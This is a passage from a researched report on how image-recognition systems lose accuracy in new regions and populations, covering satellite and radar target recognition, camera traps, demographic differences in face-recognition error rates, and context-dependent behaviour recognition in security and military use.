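The researchers also checked whether the newer images were simply harder by replacing half the training images with ones from 2013 to 2018, keeping the total the same. Accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, so much of the loss was due to outdated training data. The African images also had a different mix of categories, with fewer recreational facilities and many more single homes. This label shift may have contributed, but the overall mix in the dataset changed much less over time, so it probably doesn't explain why older African images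 were so easy. The WorldView-3 satellite began supplying images in 2014, but accuracy declined gradually rather than sharply when its images appeared.

A system can thus pass a test in a region and fail there a few years later without anyone having moved it.

### Object detectors in other climates and disasters

The Functional Map of the World task calls for one label per image, but military and humanitarian users often need boxes around individual objects, which is harder. Al Emadi (2025), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery*, tested six detectors on three new datasets. One divides images into climate zones A, B and C, which stand for tropical, dry and temperate climates in the Köppen classification that the paper cites. Another covers floods in India and the United States, and the third covers four hurricanes.

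The score is mean average precision, which combines how many real objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. It runs from 0 to 100, and it averages over ten levels of strictness about how closely a box must fit. The benchmark then calculates the loss as a percentage:

performance drop = 100 × (score with local training − score with training elsewhere) / score with local training

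Both scores come from test images of the same place, so the drop cannot be due simply to objects there being harder to find.

The table shows results for Faster R-CNN, an older detector, and Grounding DINO, a newer one pre-trained on images and text. Each detector "trained elsewhere" learned from only one other zone, country or hurricane. Where there were several such detectors, the score is their average.

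| Test images | Faster R-CNN, trained locally | Trained elsewhere | Drop | Grounding DINO, trained locally | Trained elsewhere | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate zone A | 7.2 | 3.9 | 47% | 12.9 | 7.5 | 42% |
| Climate zone B | 7.5 | 6.0 | 20% | 10.8 | 10.0 | 7% |
| Climate zone C | 7.7 | 3.4 | 56% | 13.1 | 7.1 | 46% |
| Floods, India | 4.5 | 1.3 | 71% | 6.7 | 3.3 | 51% |
| Floods, United States | 25.5 | 1.8 | 93% | 31.3 | 10.8 | 65% |
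| Hurricane Florence | 34.5 | 8.6 | 75% | 39.3 | 17.4 | 56% |
| Hurricane Harvey | 25.1 | 3.7 | 85% | 31.0 | 7.7 | 75% |

Faster R-CNN trained on images of Indian floods was almost useless on images of American ones. Grounding DINO did far better but still lost about two-thirds of its score.

The percentages are hard to interpret without the raw scores. In the climate-zone tests, no detector reached 14 even with local training, so the detectors were weak everywhere. The small drop in zone B is less reassuring than it looks, because Grounding DINO's local score was lowest there and had less room to fall. The hurricane results mix geography with other changes, because storms also differ in date and in the damage they do.

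Training on several sources usually helped. Grounding DINO's score on Hurricane Florence rose from 17.4 to 28.2 when it was trained on the other hurricanes together, but its score on Harvey rose only from 7.7 to 9.4. Some of the gain may have come from the number of images rather than their variety.

Al Emadi also examined the mistakes of three detectors trained in zone A and tested in zone B. Giving objects the wrong label contributed most to the loss in performance. The next largest source for Grounding DINO and a similar model, GLIP, was mistaking background for an object, while Faster R-CNN more often missed objects entirely. Labelling African buses as cars in street scenes was a similar failure, but the background caused fewer measurable problems in ground-level images.

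### Foundation models for satellite data

Geospatial foundation models are large networks that learn general features from huge numbers of satellite images, usually without labels. Developers then fine-tune them for a particular task. If the pre-training images cover the world well, a fine-tuned model should lose less accuracy in new places than a model trained from scratch.

*EarthShift*, a 2026 benchmark by Doerksen and Kerner, tested eight geospatial models on 11 tasks. Each task pairs a dataset like the training data with one that differs from it, for example in period, location, sensor or source, and the tasks cover five types of shift. The models consistently did around 20% worse on the shifted data, whatever their size, design or training method, though the abstract first posted gives the average as 15–20%. General vision models and models trained only on labelled data for the task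 were about as robust as the geospatial models.

That figure combines all the shift types, so it does not measure how much performance drops when a model is used in another country. No model was best on every shift type. Among fully fine-tuned models, each of the top three came first on one or two.

*MMEarth-Bench* (2026) is closer to a purely geographic test. It has five environmental tasks with data from around the world, including test sets that differ from the training data. Pre-training generally made models more robust when they had few labelled examples, but they still generalised poorly to new regions. These benchmarks measure how much accuracy models lose but not what the models were relying on, which researchers can investigate more directly with radar.

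### How a background becomes a shortcut

Synthetic aperture radar, or SAR, sends microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes from many points along its path into one detailed image. It works at night and through cloud, which makes it valuable to armed forces. The brightness of each spot depends on how strongly it reflects the pulses back, so a SAR image of a tank looks little like a photograph of one. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, describe the classic recognition system, which screens a large scene for possible targets, discards those that are clutter (echoes from the surroundings), and then identifies the type of each remaining target. The experiments below test the last step on small cut-out images that each contain one vehicle.

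For more than 25 years, the main test has been MSTAR, a set of airborne radar images of ten types of military vehicle, released by American defence agencies in the 1990s. Each image is cropped to centre on a vehicle standing in open grassland. In the standard version of the test, networks train on images taken with the radar pointing 17° below the horizontal and are tested on images taken at 15°. Recent networks get about 99% right. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *ATRNet-STAR* that over half of the studies in the field still rely on MSTAR, and note that most of MSTAR's public images come from one location.

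Suppose that a team collecting such data parks a tank on one patch of grass and a truck on another, then flies past each many times. All the tank images show the same patch of ground, so the network can lower its training loss by using either the texture of the grass or the gun barrel. The test images come from the same flights, so using the grass also raises the test score. If the tank later appears in a factory yard, the network may misidentify it because the yard happens to resemble the ground around some other vehicle.

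Something similar happened in MSTAR. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) recounts that Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting clutter that the training and test images shared. They warned against drawing conclusions about real conditions from MSTAR results. The details of the collection that might explain the shared clutter are not public. Another team later removed the clutter from the images given to a trained network, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Masking the vehicle instead reduced it to 27%.

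### The masking experiments

ATRNet-STAR is the Chinese successor to MSTAR, made at the National University of Defense Technology. A drone carrying radar recorded 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to trucks, in five scenes: a city, a factory, sandstone terrain, woodland and bare soil. It flew at several heights to obtain depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. Liu and colleagues count 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this includes each image twice, in two coordinate systems. Some vehicles are off-centre in the cut-outs, and many have trees and buildings nearby.

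The dataset's ordinary test randomly divides images from all five scenes, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. In the much harder scene-change test, models train on 19,584 images from the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and are tested on 77,791 from the city, factory and woodland. Liu and colleagues suspected that background interference caused the very low scores on this test, but did not measure it directly.

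Shaya later did so by hiding part of each image. In one version of the data, Shaya covered the vehicle with a black square, leaving only the background. In another, Shaya kept the area inside the square and blacked out everything outside it. The square was the same size for every vehicle in a given test, so the network could not use its size to identify the vehicle type. Shaya trained a separate network, a modern design called ConvNeXt, on each version and tested it on images masked in the same way. The figures below are averages of three training runs.

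| Accuracy (%) | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle square only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 10 |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, training scenes | 96.8 | 75.6 | 94.7 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 2.5 |

For the MSTAR background test, Shaya blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 image, leaving a frame of clutter 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time. Accuracy was almost the same when the blacked-out area was only 64 pixels across, so the useful information was spread through the clutter rather than concentrated around the vehicle's edges.

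ATRNet-STAR still contained the shortcut, even though its data came from five scenes. On the random split, the background-only network was right 63.3% of the time, about 25 times as often as guessing. Because the vehicles are off centre, the position of the square mask might have helped the network, so Shaya also trained a network on only the mask's outline. It scored 5.2%, which rules out position as the main explanation.

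Shadows may also leak information about the car. At a depression angle of 15°, a car 1.5 metres tall casts a radar shadow about 5.6 metres long on flat ground. The square on ATRNet-STAR is probably about 10 to 12 metres across and centred on the car, so the end of the shadow could fall outside it. But the background-only network scored only 6.9% on new scenes, so anything it had learned from shadows was of little use there.

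These background-only results show that the clutter contains enough information to identify many vehicles. They do not show how much a network uses the clutter when the vehicle is also visible, because these networks were trained on images without the vehicle. The scene-change results are better evidence of that. Networks trained on whole images scored 22.8% in new scenes, while those trained on the vehicle square scored 30.8%. The background had helped slightly in the familiar scenes but was misleading in the new ones. Removing it helped in the city, the factory and the woodland.

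### Why removing the background is not enough

The network trained on whole images was 74 percentage points less accurate on the new scenes than on the training scenes. Removing the background recovered 8 of those points, about 11% of the loss. Even with the background hidden, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 30.8%, so a system that no longer relied on the background would still be wrong more than two-thirds of the time on the new scenes.

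The 11% probably underestimates the background's role, because the square still contains some ground. The square is 80 by 80 pixels, and the median box around a vehicle is 45 by 45, which fills about a third of it. A network trained on these squares could still learn to rely on the texture of the sandstone next to a truck, which would be missing in the city. Masking along the exact outline of each vehicle would give a better estimate.

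Other causes must account for much of the rest, and Liu and colleagues identify several. In the factory, buildings and roadside trees can block the radar, an effect called occlusion, so less energy returns from a vehicle in their shadow. In woodland, trees often cause layover, a distortion specific to radar. The sensor places each echo according to its distance, and the top of a tall tree can be closer to the aircraft than the trunk is. The treetop then appears shifted towards the aircraft, and its echoes add to those of any vehicle there.

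A vehicle's radar signature, or how it appears in radar images, can also change when nothing covers the vehicle, because pulses bounce between it and nearby surfaces. Liu and colleagues compared images of one SUV model at the same viewing angle in bare soil, factory and woodland scenes, and found obvious differences. The vehicle's shadow, which helps reveal its shape on open ground, was also less distinct in the complex scenes.

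Training images from similar surroundings should help when a vehicle's signature changes but still contains enough information, but they cannot restore the missing echoes when a building blocks the radar completely. In the ordinary ATRNet-STAR test, networks trained on images from all five scenes got over 90% right, which suggests that many vehicles in complex scenes are still recognisable. That test probably overstates how recognisable they are, because images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set. Liu and colleagues also could not label some heavily occluded vehicles, so the hardest cases may be missing from both tests.

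The 74-point loss in the scene-change test is measured against a favourable baseline, because the 96.8% comes from images set aside from the training scenes, and Shaya used those same images to choose when to stop training. The training data are also narrow. Bare soil contains only 11 of the 40 vehicle types, so the network saw the other 29 in a single scene. More varied training scenes might recover much more of the loss than masking did.

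Some published methods do better by separating a vehicle from its surroundings. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, HDANet, which also learns to outline the target, scored 33.6% across the new scenes, compared with 16.5% for ConvNeXt. The difference was greatest in woodland, where HDANet scored 27.6% and ConvNeXt 4.2%. But Shaya's ConvNeXt reached 20.0% in woodland with different training settings, so small differences between methods may be due to training settings.

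Pre-training on radar images did not solve the problem either. SARATR-X, a foundation model, was trained to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. It matched ConvNeXt's accuracy on whole MSTAR images, but with the vehicle removed it scored 79.2%, about six points higher than ConvNeXt. On new ATRNet-STAR scenes, it classified 16.8% of whole images and 26.1% of vehicle squares correctly. Shaya suggests that learning to fill in terrain may have made the model better at recognising terrain, but did not test this.

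### Viewing angles and incomplete libraries

A new deployment region can also bring a new viewing angle, because an aircraft that has to stay farther from its target images it from a shallower angle. To measure the effect on accuracy, Shaya trained networks on images taken at some depression angles and tested them at others, keeping the total number of training images the same. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°.

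Adding training angles did not help when the total number of training images stayed fixed. At a gap of 15°, accuracy was about 58% with one training angle and 56% with three. A network tested at 45° scored 71.0% after training at 30° alone, but 63.9% when half of its training images came from 15° instead. The images from additional angles replaced images closer to the test conditions, which would have been more useful. Much larger training sets might not have this problem.

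Shaya then simulated a military reference library with gaps. Networks trained on images of 30 vehicle types at both a familiar angle and the test angle, but saw another 10 types only at the familiar angle. When the two angles were 45° apart, including the test-angle images of the 30 types reduced accuracy on the other 10 from 22.4% to 9.0%, compared with training on no test-angle images at all.

The likely reason is another shortcut. Every training image from the test angle showed one of the 30 types, so the look of that angle became a clue to the answer. The network assigned 89.5% of the images of the 10 missing types to one of the 30, when random wrong guesses would do so about 75% of the time. Meanwhile, it recognised the 30 types themselves 68.6% of the time, so a user checking its performance on those would have little reason to suspect the errors. (Shaya calls the wrong answers confident,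 but the experiment recorded which label the network chose, not how confident it was.)

The same thing could happen with terrain, although this experiment did not test it. If all the desert images in a training set show civilian trucks, and tanks appear only on grass, desert becomes evidence for a truck. Adding more desert images that show only trucks could then make the system worse at recognising a tank there. A count of images per region would not reveal this problem, because it does not record which objects appear in which landscapes.

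The operator knows the viewing angle of each image and can calculate how far that angle is from the nearest training image of every vehicle type. Shaya recommends sending the image to a human analyst when the gap is large.

### Camera traps

A camera trap takes a picture when an animal or person passes. It usually stays in one place for months, so thousands of its pictures have almost the same background. If one camera mostly photographs deer, a model trained on its pictures can learn to predict "deer" from the shape of a nearby tree instead of from the animal.

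In 2018, Sara Beery and colleagues published *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, an early study of this problem. They found that systems for recognizing animals in images did very well at camera locations from the training data and much worse at new ones. Performance dropped more for identifying the animal than for detecting it.

The iWildCam task in *WILDS* repeated the comparison on a larger scale. As *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021) describes it, the training set has about 130,000 photographs from 243 cameras, the test set comes from 48 other cameras, and there are 182 species to distinguish. The main score is based on F1, which combines precision and recall for each species:

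F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The benchmark averages F1 across species, so a rare cat counts as much as a common antelope. The standard network scored 47.0 on new pictures from familiar cameras and 31.0 on pictures from new cameras. The benchmark assigned cameras to training and testing at random, so the pictures from new cameras should not have been systematically harder in themselves. Even 47.0 is a modest score, which suggests that many rare species are hard to recognise anywhere.

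Part of the difficulty is label shift, because each camera photographs only a few of the species in the full collection. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) follows individual cameras through successive periods. In one group of 32 cameras, each has between 7 and 17 classes. A system choosing among 182 species could therefore name many that do not live near the camera, and a local species list could rule some of these out.

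An average over cameras can hide a complete failure at one of them, but the score at the worst camera can be just as misleading. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026), which uses iWildCam to test a new training method, points out that some cameras have only a handful of test pictures, so a single error can determine the worst-camera result. It instead reports an average over cameras with at least 50 pictures, which is more stable but leaves out the cameras with the fewest pictures.

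Anti-poaching teams use similar cameras to look for people and vehicles. The 16-point drop on iWildCam cannot be used to estimate how many poachers such a system would miss, because telling a person from an antelope is much easier than telling two antelope species apart. But poachers appear in very few pictures, so even a small rise in false alarms at a new location could make the real alarms hard to find. Rangers may also need to move cameras, for instance when poachers start using another trail. The background changes with each move, so the accuracy rangers measured at the old position may no longer apply.

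## Face recognition across populations

A face matcher compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person, rather than choosing from a list of labels. It can do this for people who were not in its training data. But it learned which facial differences matter from the people in that data, so it may be worse at telling people apart in a population that the data included few pictures of.

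### From two photographs to a score

Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the steps of face recognition in a talk, *Face Recognition* (2026). The software finds the face in each photograph and aligns it. A neural network then turns each face into a list of numbers, called a template, and the software compares the two templates to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold set by the system's owner, the system reports a match. Developers use different scales for their scores, and NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* warns that a score is not the probability of a match.

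A false match occurs when the similarity score for photographs of two different people reaches the threshold. A false non-match occurs when the score for two photographs of the same person falls below it. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that produce a match.

If the network produces more similar templates for people in one population than for people in another, pairs of strangers in the first population will get higher similarity scores, and more of them will pass the same threshold. Most systems use a single threshold for everyone because they cannot adjust it to the person in the picture.

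For one algorithm from 2023, NIST gives a false match rate of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. This gap of more than 200 times combines the effects of origin, sex and age. Among men aged 20 to 35, the rates Grother marks for the same algorithm still vary about fifteenfold by region of birth, from 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550.

### False alarms in a watchlist search

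A watchlist search compares each passer-by with everyone on the list, so even a tiny false match rate adds up. If f is the false match rate, N is the number of people on the list and the comparisons are independent, then

chance of a false alarm = 1 − (1 − f)^N

This is close to N × f when the result is small. Suppose a border post screens 20,000 travellers a day against a watchlist of 1,000 people. Two of the travellers are on the list, and the system finds both.

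| | False match rate of 1 in 1,000,000 | False match rate of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm per traveller | 0.1% | 1% |
| False alarms per day | 20 | 199 |
| Correct alarms per day | 2 | 2 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 9% | 1% |

When the false match rate is ten times higher, the officers have about ten times as many innocent people to question, even with the same software and threshold.

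The make-up of the watchlist also matters, because most false matches are between people of the same sex and similar origin. NIST gives the example of a list of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men and zero between the sexes. If 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not on the list walk past, the women will set off about 200 false alarms and the men 8. A matcher that often confuses West Africans might therefore cause little trouble at a European airport with few West Africans on its watchlist, and a great deal in West Africa. (The formula does not fit every product. Some search algorithms keep the false alarm rate roughly constant as the list grows.)

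### NIST's 2019 study

The best-known measurements of these differences come from Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from US government files: mugshots and photographs from immigration-benefit applications, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the others, the researchers used country of birth as a rough proxy and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

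On the good-quality application photographs, false match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. The rates often differed by a factor of 100 between countries. They were also two to five times higher for women than for men, and higher for children and the elderly. False non-match rates usually varied by a factor of less than three.

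Some algorithms developed in China did not produce the usual excess of false matches on East Asian faces. Their false match rates on these faces were low, and sometimes lower than on white faces.

### Whether training coverage is the cause

The Chinese results rule out the explanation that East Asian faces are inherently harder for any algorithm to tell apart. They are also consistent with developers' algorithms being most accurate on the kinds of faces most common in their data. Grother and colleagues treat the developer's location as a proxy for the racial mix of the training data, and note that other researchers had observed in 2011 that this location mattered.

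A developer's location is only a proxy for its training data. NIST tested the algorithms as submitted, without seeing the training data, and did not try to explain the results. A Chinese company could also have tuned its software to tell apart strangers who resemble its main customers, which might produce the same pattern even if its training images were less skewed. Location is also a poor guide to how well software works on small populations within a country. In the American mugshots, for example, false match rates were highest for American Indians.

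A direct test would train the same network on different mixtures of faces and compare the results on the same photographs, much as Kalluri and colleagues did with objects from the United States and Asia. NIST cannot do this in its evaluation because companies submit finished products.

NIST now puts more weight on training-data coverage as a cause of uneven error rates. *FRTE Demographics*, the page for its current evaluation, explains that false match rates can vary because a group is under-represented in the training images. The leaderboard slides, updated in December 2025, more firmly name two causes: developers do not train on diverse data, and they do not train algorithms to equalise false positive rates. A company could therefore train on faces from every region and still leave a large gap in false positive rates if it trained the network only for overall accuracy.

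The current results also show that large gaps are avoidable. NIST searched a gallery of about 350,000 people from four regions. With one algorithm, East Asian women had about 200 times as many false alarms per search as Eastern European women. The gallery held more than three times as many East Asian women, so their false alarm rate per comparison was closer to 60 times as high. With another algorithm, no group had more than three times the false alarm rate of Eastern European women. A buyer therefore needs results for the specific algorithm, because an industry average would not describe either of these.

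### Image quality, exposure and threshold choice

Poor photography is an alternative explanation for some of the errors, but it mainly causes missed matches (false non-matches). Cameras can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or short people at an angle. In the 2019 study, Black people had the lowest false non-match rates in the mugshots, which police take with standardised equipment. In the lower-quality border pictures, false non-match rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. This reversal suggests that photography caused the difference, although the two sets contain different people and the time between photographs may also have differed.

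Differences in false matches between populations are harder to attribute to the camera, because they are large even in good portraits. Still, Grother shows that shrinking a face to 32 by 24 pixels can give strangers a high similarity score, and that false matches increase when people turn their heads. NIST says that poor image quality may widen or narrow the gap between populations, depending on the algorithm. Good results on passport photographs therefore do not show how well a matcher will perform on distant faces from a street camera.

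The threshold determines how many errors result from a given difference in scores. Developers often recommend a threshold after internal trials, whose participants may not resemble the population where the system is used. NIST advises owners to test the installed system and set the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate.

### Official tests of British police systems

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) shows the drawback of a higher threshold. The laboratory tested the Cognitec software that British police use to search the Police National Database. It searched photographs of 401 volunteers against about 180,000 custody images, roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. Below, "false alarms" are searches that returned a match for someone who was not in the database, and "found" is the share of searches that returned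 the right person.

| Result (%) | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, White | 11.6 | 0.04 | 0 |
| False alarms, Asian | 43.7 | 4.0 | 0 |
| False alarms, Black | 51.0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Found, White | 99.7 | 98.7 | 91.3 |
| Found, Asian | 100 | 99.4 | 97.9 |
| Found, Black | 99.8 | 99.2 | 86.9 |

Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated the false alarms, which had affected groups unequally. But at that setting the software missed 13% of Black people who were in the database, compared with 2% of Asian people.

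An uneven database or different cameras can't easily explain the gap in false alarms, since the reference images were balanced and the laboratory photographed all the volunteers under similar conditions. A general shortage of Black faces in training would not fully explain it either, because at a threshold of 0.8 the false alarm rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. These estimates are imprecise, as they rest on 60 Black women and 51 Black men. "Asian" in this test mostly means people of South Asian background, so the results are weak evidence about the East Asian faces in NIST's study.

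Police forces successfully lobbied to keep using the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told it about the bias earlier. The software was also out of date, and Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions had significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm with no statistically significant bias and would test it in early 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial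 recognition checks fail minorities*.

Live recognition, which checks passers-by against a watchlist, performed better in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The laboratory used street video from London and Cardiff in which volunteers walked past the cameras. At a threshold of 55, the system recognised people on the watchlist 89% of the time. With a watchlist of 18,000, it would raise a false alarm for an estimated 1 in 5,700 people.

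The laboratory considered the system equitable at this threshold because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence of equal treatment, because with only seven false alarms, from three people, the test could have detected only a very large difference. At a threshold of 50, there were 21 false alarms and the differences were significant. The estimated false-alarm rate for Black women at that threshold was about 1 in 375 with a watchlist of 18,000, which exceeds the limit of 1 in 1,000 that British police guidance suggests for most uses. With a watchlist of 1,800, it would be about 1 in 3,700.

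Street conditions affected recognition about as much as people's ethnicity and sex did. At a threshold of 55, the system recognised 84% to 93% of people depending on the filming day, and 86% to 94% depending on their ethnicity and sex. The mix of volunteers also changed from day to day, so the two effects are not fully separate.

In some investigations, police use no similarity threshold. The system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces. If the suspect is not in the database, every one of them is wrong, and a human reviewer has to reject them all. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken face matches, as of March 2026.

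### CloudWalk and Zimbabwe

A company that lacks face data from a population can try to get it through that population's government. In 2018 the Chinese company CloudWalk signed a framework agreement with Zimbabwe. According to Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt selects CloudWalk for mass facial recognition project*, the agreement covered face recognition for financial services, airports, and railway and bus stations, and help setting up a national face database. *Facial recognition technology and privacy rights* (2018), from the media-freedom group MISA Zimbabwe, called the details of Zimbabwe's April 2018 agreements with China "sketchy" and relied on the Chinese outlet Global Times for its account of the CloudWalk agreement.

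Reports differ on how far the project went. Foreign Policy reported in 2018 that the agreement was on hold until Zimbabwe's election on 30 July. Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe's biometric ID scheme (and China's AI aspirations) threw a wrench* (2020) says the deal allows CloudWalk to train its algorithms on Zimbabweans' data. The headline of Biometric Update's *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean's face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking* (June 2022) implies that CloudWalk already had the face data, but the article says only that the company was "getting nearer" to a database of all registered voters. There is good evidence that an agreement existed, but not that CloudWalk received the voters' photographs, trained on them or became more accurate as a result.

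A voter roll would also have limits as training data, even if the voters had consented. It may hold only one photograph of each person, which is enough to measure how often the software confuses different Zimbabweans, and so to choose a local threshold. But to learn to recognise the same person in different light or years later, the software generally has to be trained on several photographs of each person.

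Grother uses a CloudWalk algorithm from December 2020 to show that a highly accurate matcher can still have uneven false match rates, and notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces. Grother's chart includes Kenya and Nigeria but not Zimbabwe. Even a later improvement on African faces would not show that training on Zimbabwean photographs had helped, because CloudWalk could also have changed its network or its other training data.

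## Human behaviour that means different things in different places

A group of armed men can be a threat in one place and not in another, so behaviour recognition software may detect every person, object and movement in a scene correctly and still give the scene the wrong label. Face matching does not have this problem, because whether two photographs show the same person does not depend on where they were taken.

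### From movement to intent

A camera records only what is visible, such as where people stand, what they carry and how they move. Security staff usually want to know what those people intend, such as whether a man reaching into his coat is about to draw a weapon. The software infers intent from movement using associations in its training data. Those associations partly reflect the customs of the region the data came from, so they can fail elsewhere even if the software detects the movements perfectly.

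Local custom shapes the meaning of some kinds of behaviour more than others. It matters a great deal for emblems, which are gestures with a precise, culturally learned meaning. A thumbs up signals approval in many Western cultures but can be offensive in parts of the Middle East, according to *Decoding Psychological States Through Movement* (2026). Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mind the Gesture* that gestures accompanying speech follow more universal patterns. Some events mean much the same anywhere. A person lying on a railway track is in danger in every country, so a system can detect this with little knowledge of local customs. That knowledge matters mainly for labels that imply a purpose, such as "aggressive", "suspicious" or "hostile".

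### Two villages

A classifier that receives only video must give identical videos the same label, even if the people in them are doing different things. For example, a drone might film twenty wedding guests gathering outside a house with rifles, which they will fire into the air by local custom. An identical video from another village might show men gathering before they attack a checkpoint. The classifier will be wrong about one of the videos. A larger network could not avoid this error, and a sharper camera would help only if it revealed a difference between the two scenes.

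No two real videos are identical, but the same problem appears in the statistics. The invented figures below are for two regions with the same number of attacks, but in the second region guests often bring rifles to weddings.

| | First region | Second region |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherings in a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Armed gatherings before an attack | 8 | 8 |
| Armed weddings | 2 | 392 |
| Share of armed gatherings that precede an attack | 80% | 2% |

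A system trained in the first region learns to give an armed gathering a threat score of 80%, which is well calibrated there. If it gives the same score in the second region, weddings will set off 392 of its 400 alarms.

This is concept shift, because the same input should be labelled differently in the two regions. Label shift cannot explain it, because attacks are equally common in both regions, so correcting for a change in their frequency would not change the scores. Unlabelled local video would show that armed gatherings are 40 times as common in the second region, but not whether the extra gatherings are weddings or attacks, so someone has to find out what they were for.

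### Whether more context solves the problem

One objection is that the gatherings in the two villages look alike only because the system has too little information. A wedding has music, food and children, and the men may have arrived with their families. If the system also received sound, a longer recording and a calendar of local festivals, it could tell the two gatherings apart. The failure would then come from a gap in coverage, which developers could fill with examples of armed weddings.

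The objection can be written as a formula. Let x be the video, y the label and c the context, such as the occasion for the gathering. Then

P(y given x) = sum over all contexts c of P(y given x and c) × P(c given x)

If the context c is complete enough, P(y given x and c) is the same everywhere. For example, armed men at a wedding with no plan to attack are harmless in both regions. Only P(c given x) differs, because an armed gathering is far more likely to be a wedding in the second region. Adding c to the input therefore removes the concept shift.

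This is correct in principle and a good reason to give systems more context, but the sensor has to be able to capture that context. A drone high above a village may not pick up music or show who is related to whom, and the men's plans may leave no visible trace until they act. People who know the region would also still need to label the new examples.

Fighters can also exploit context. If the system treats music and children as signs of a harmless event, an armed group can meet at a real wedding. The correct label may then depend on which guests the user is asking about. With more context, fewer scenes are ambiguous, but some will remain, and developers cannot tell how many from the size of the training set.

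### Hypothetical cases from warfare

The best-known military examples of this problem are hypothetical. They come from 2025 work on bias in military AI by Bruun and Bo, two researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Their full study, *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, drew on existing literature, five expert interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed invented cases.

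In one hypothetical case, a system learns from data in which enemy fighters are groups of young men carrying weapons. It then classifies men who are hunting, or celebrating with gunfire, as targets. In another, a system searches for temporary command posts, which are ordinary buildings that an armed group has started to use. It has to classify a building partly by the people moving in and around it, so it may mistake a religious gathering for enemy activity.

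The third example involves phone data instead of images. A system treats the use of prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although many civilians, such as migrant workers, also use them. The system could correctly detect every prepaid card and still misidentify civilians as enemies. All these cases use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for something the system cannot measure directly.

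A proxy can also cause the system to miss a sign that a person is harmless. The workshop's participants considered a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target, that would not attack anyone who held both arms above their head. Several warned that gestures of surrender depend on context and culture, so the weapon might attack a person who was surrendering in another way. Real examples of surrender are also rare, so it is hard to collect enough training data.

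These cases show how a misreading could happen, but not how often it does. They also depend on human choices, such as defining the enemy very broadly or attacking without further checks. Human analysts can make the same mistakes, and armies used proxies long before AI. Bruun and Bo argue that AI adds to the danger because it produces more recommendations and produces them faster, leaving less time to notice an error. A reviewer who knows the region might recognise a wedding, but one who does not could easily approve the system's mistake.

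### Recognising actions across regions

There is little direct evidence of how often a detector of threatening conduct trained in one country raises false alarms about ordinary conduct in another. The most direct experiment would use the same kind of camera in both countries and have local people label the videos. The experiments below each measure part of the problem, mostly with everyday actions, gestures and manners rather than threats.

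Piergiovanni and Ryoo (2020), in *AViD Dataset*, compared action recognition across world regions. They searched several video sites in 22 languages and assembled about 450,000 clips of 887 kinds of action. In Kinetics-400, a common older dataset, 59% of the videos come from North America and 0.8% from Africa, according to its makers. Piergiovanni and Ryoo trained the same type of network on each dataset, then tested both versions on AViD clips of the 397 actions the datasets share.

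| Accuracy on AViD clips (%) | North America | Europe | Latin America | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Kinetics-400 | 72.8 | 71.2 | 68.3 | 61.5 | 58.4 |
| Trained on AViD | 75.2 | 74.3 | 74.5 | 74.9 | 71.4 |

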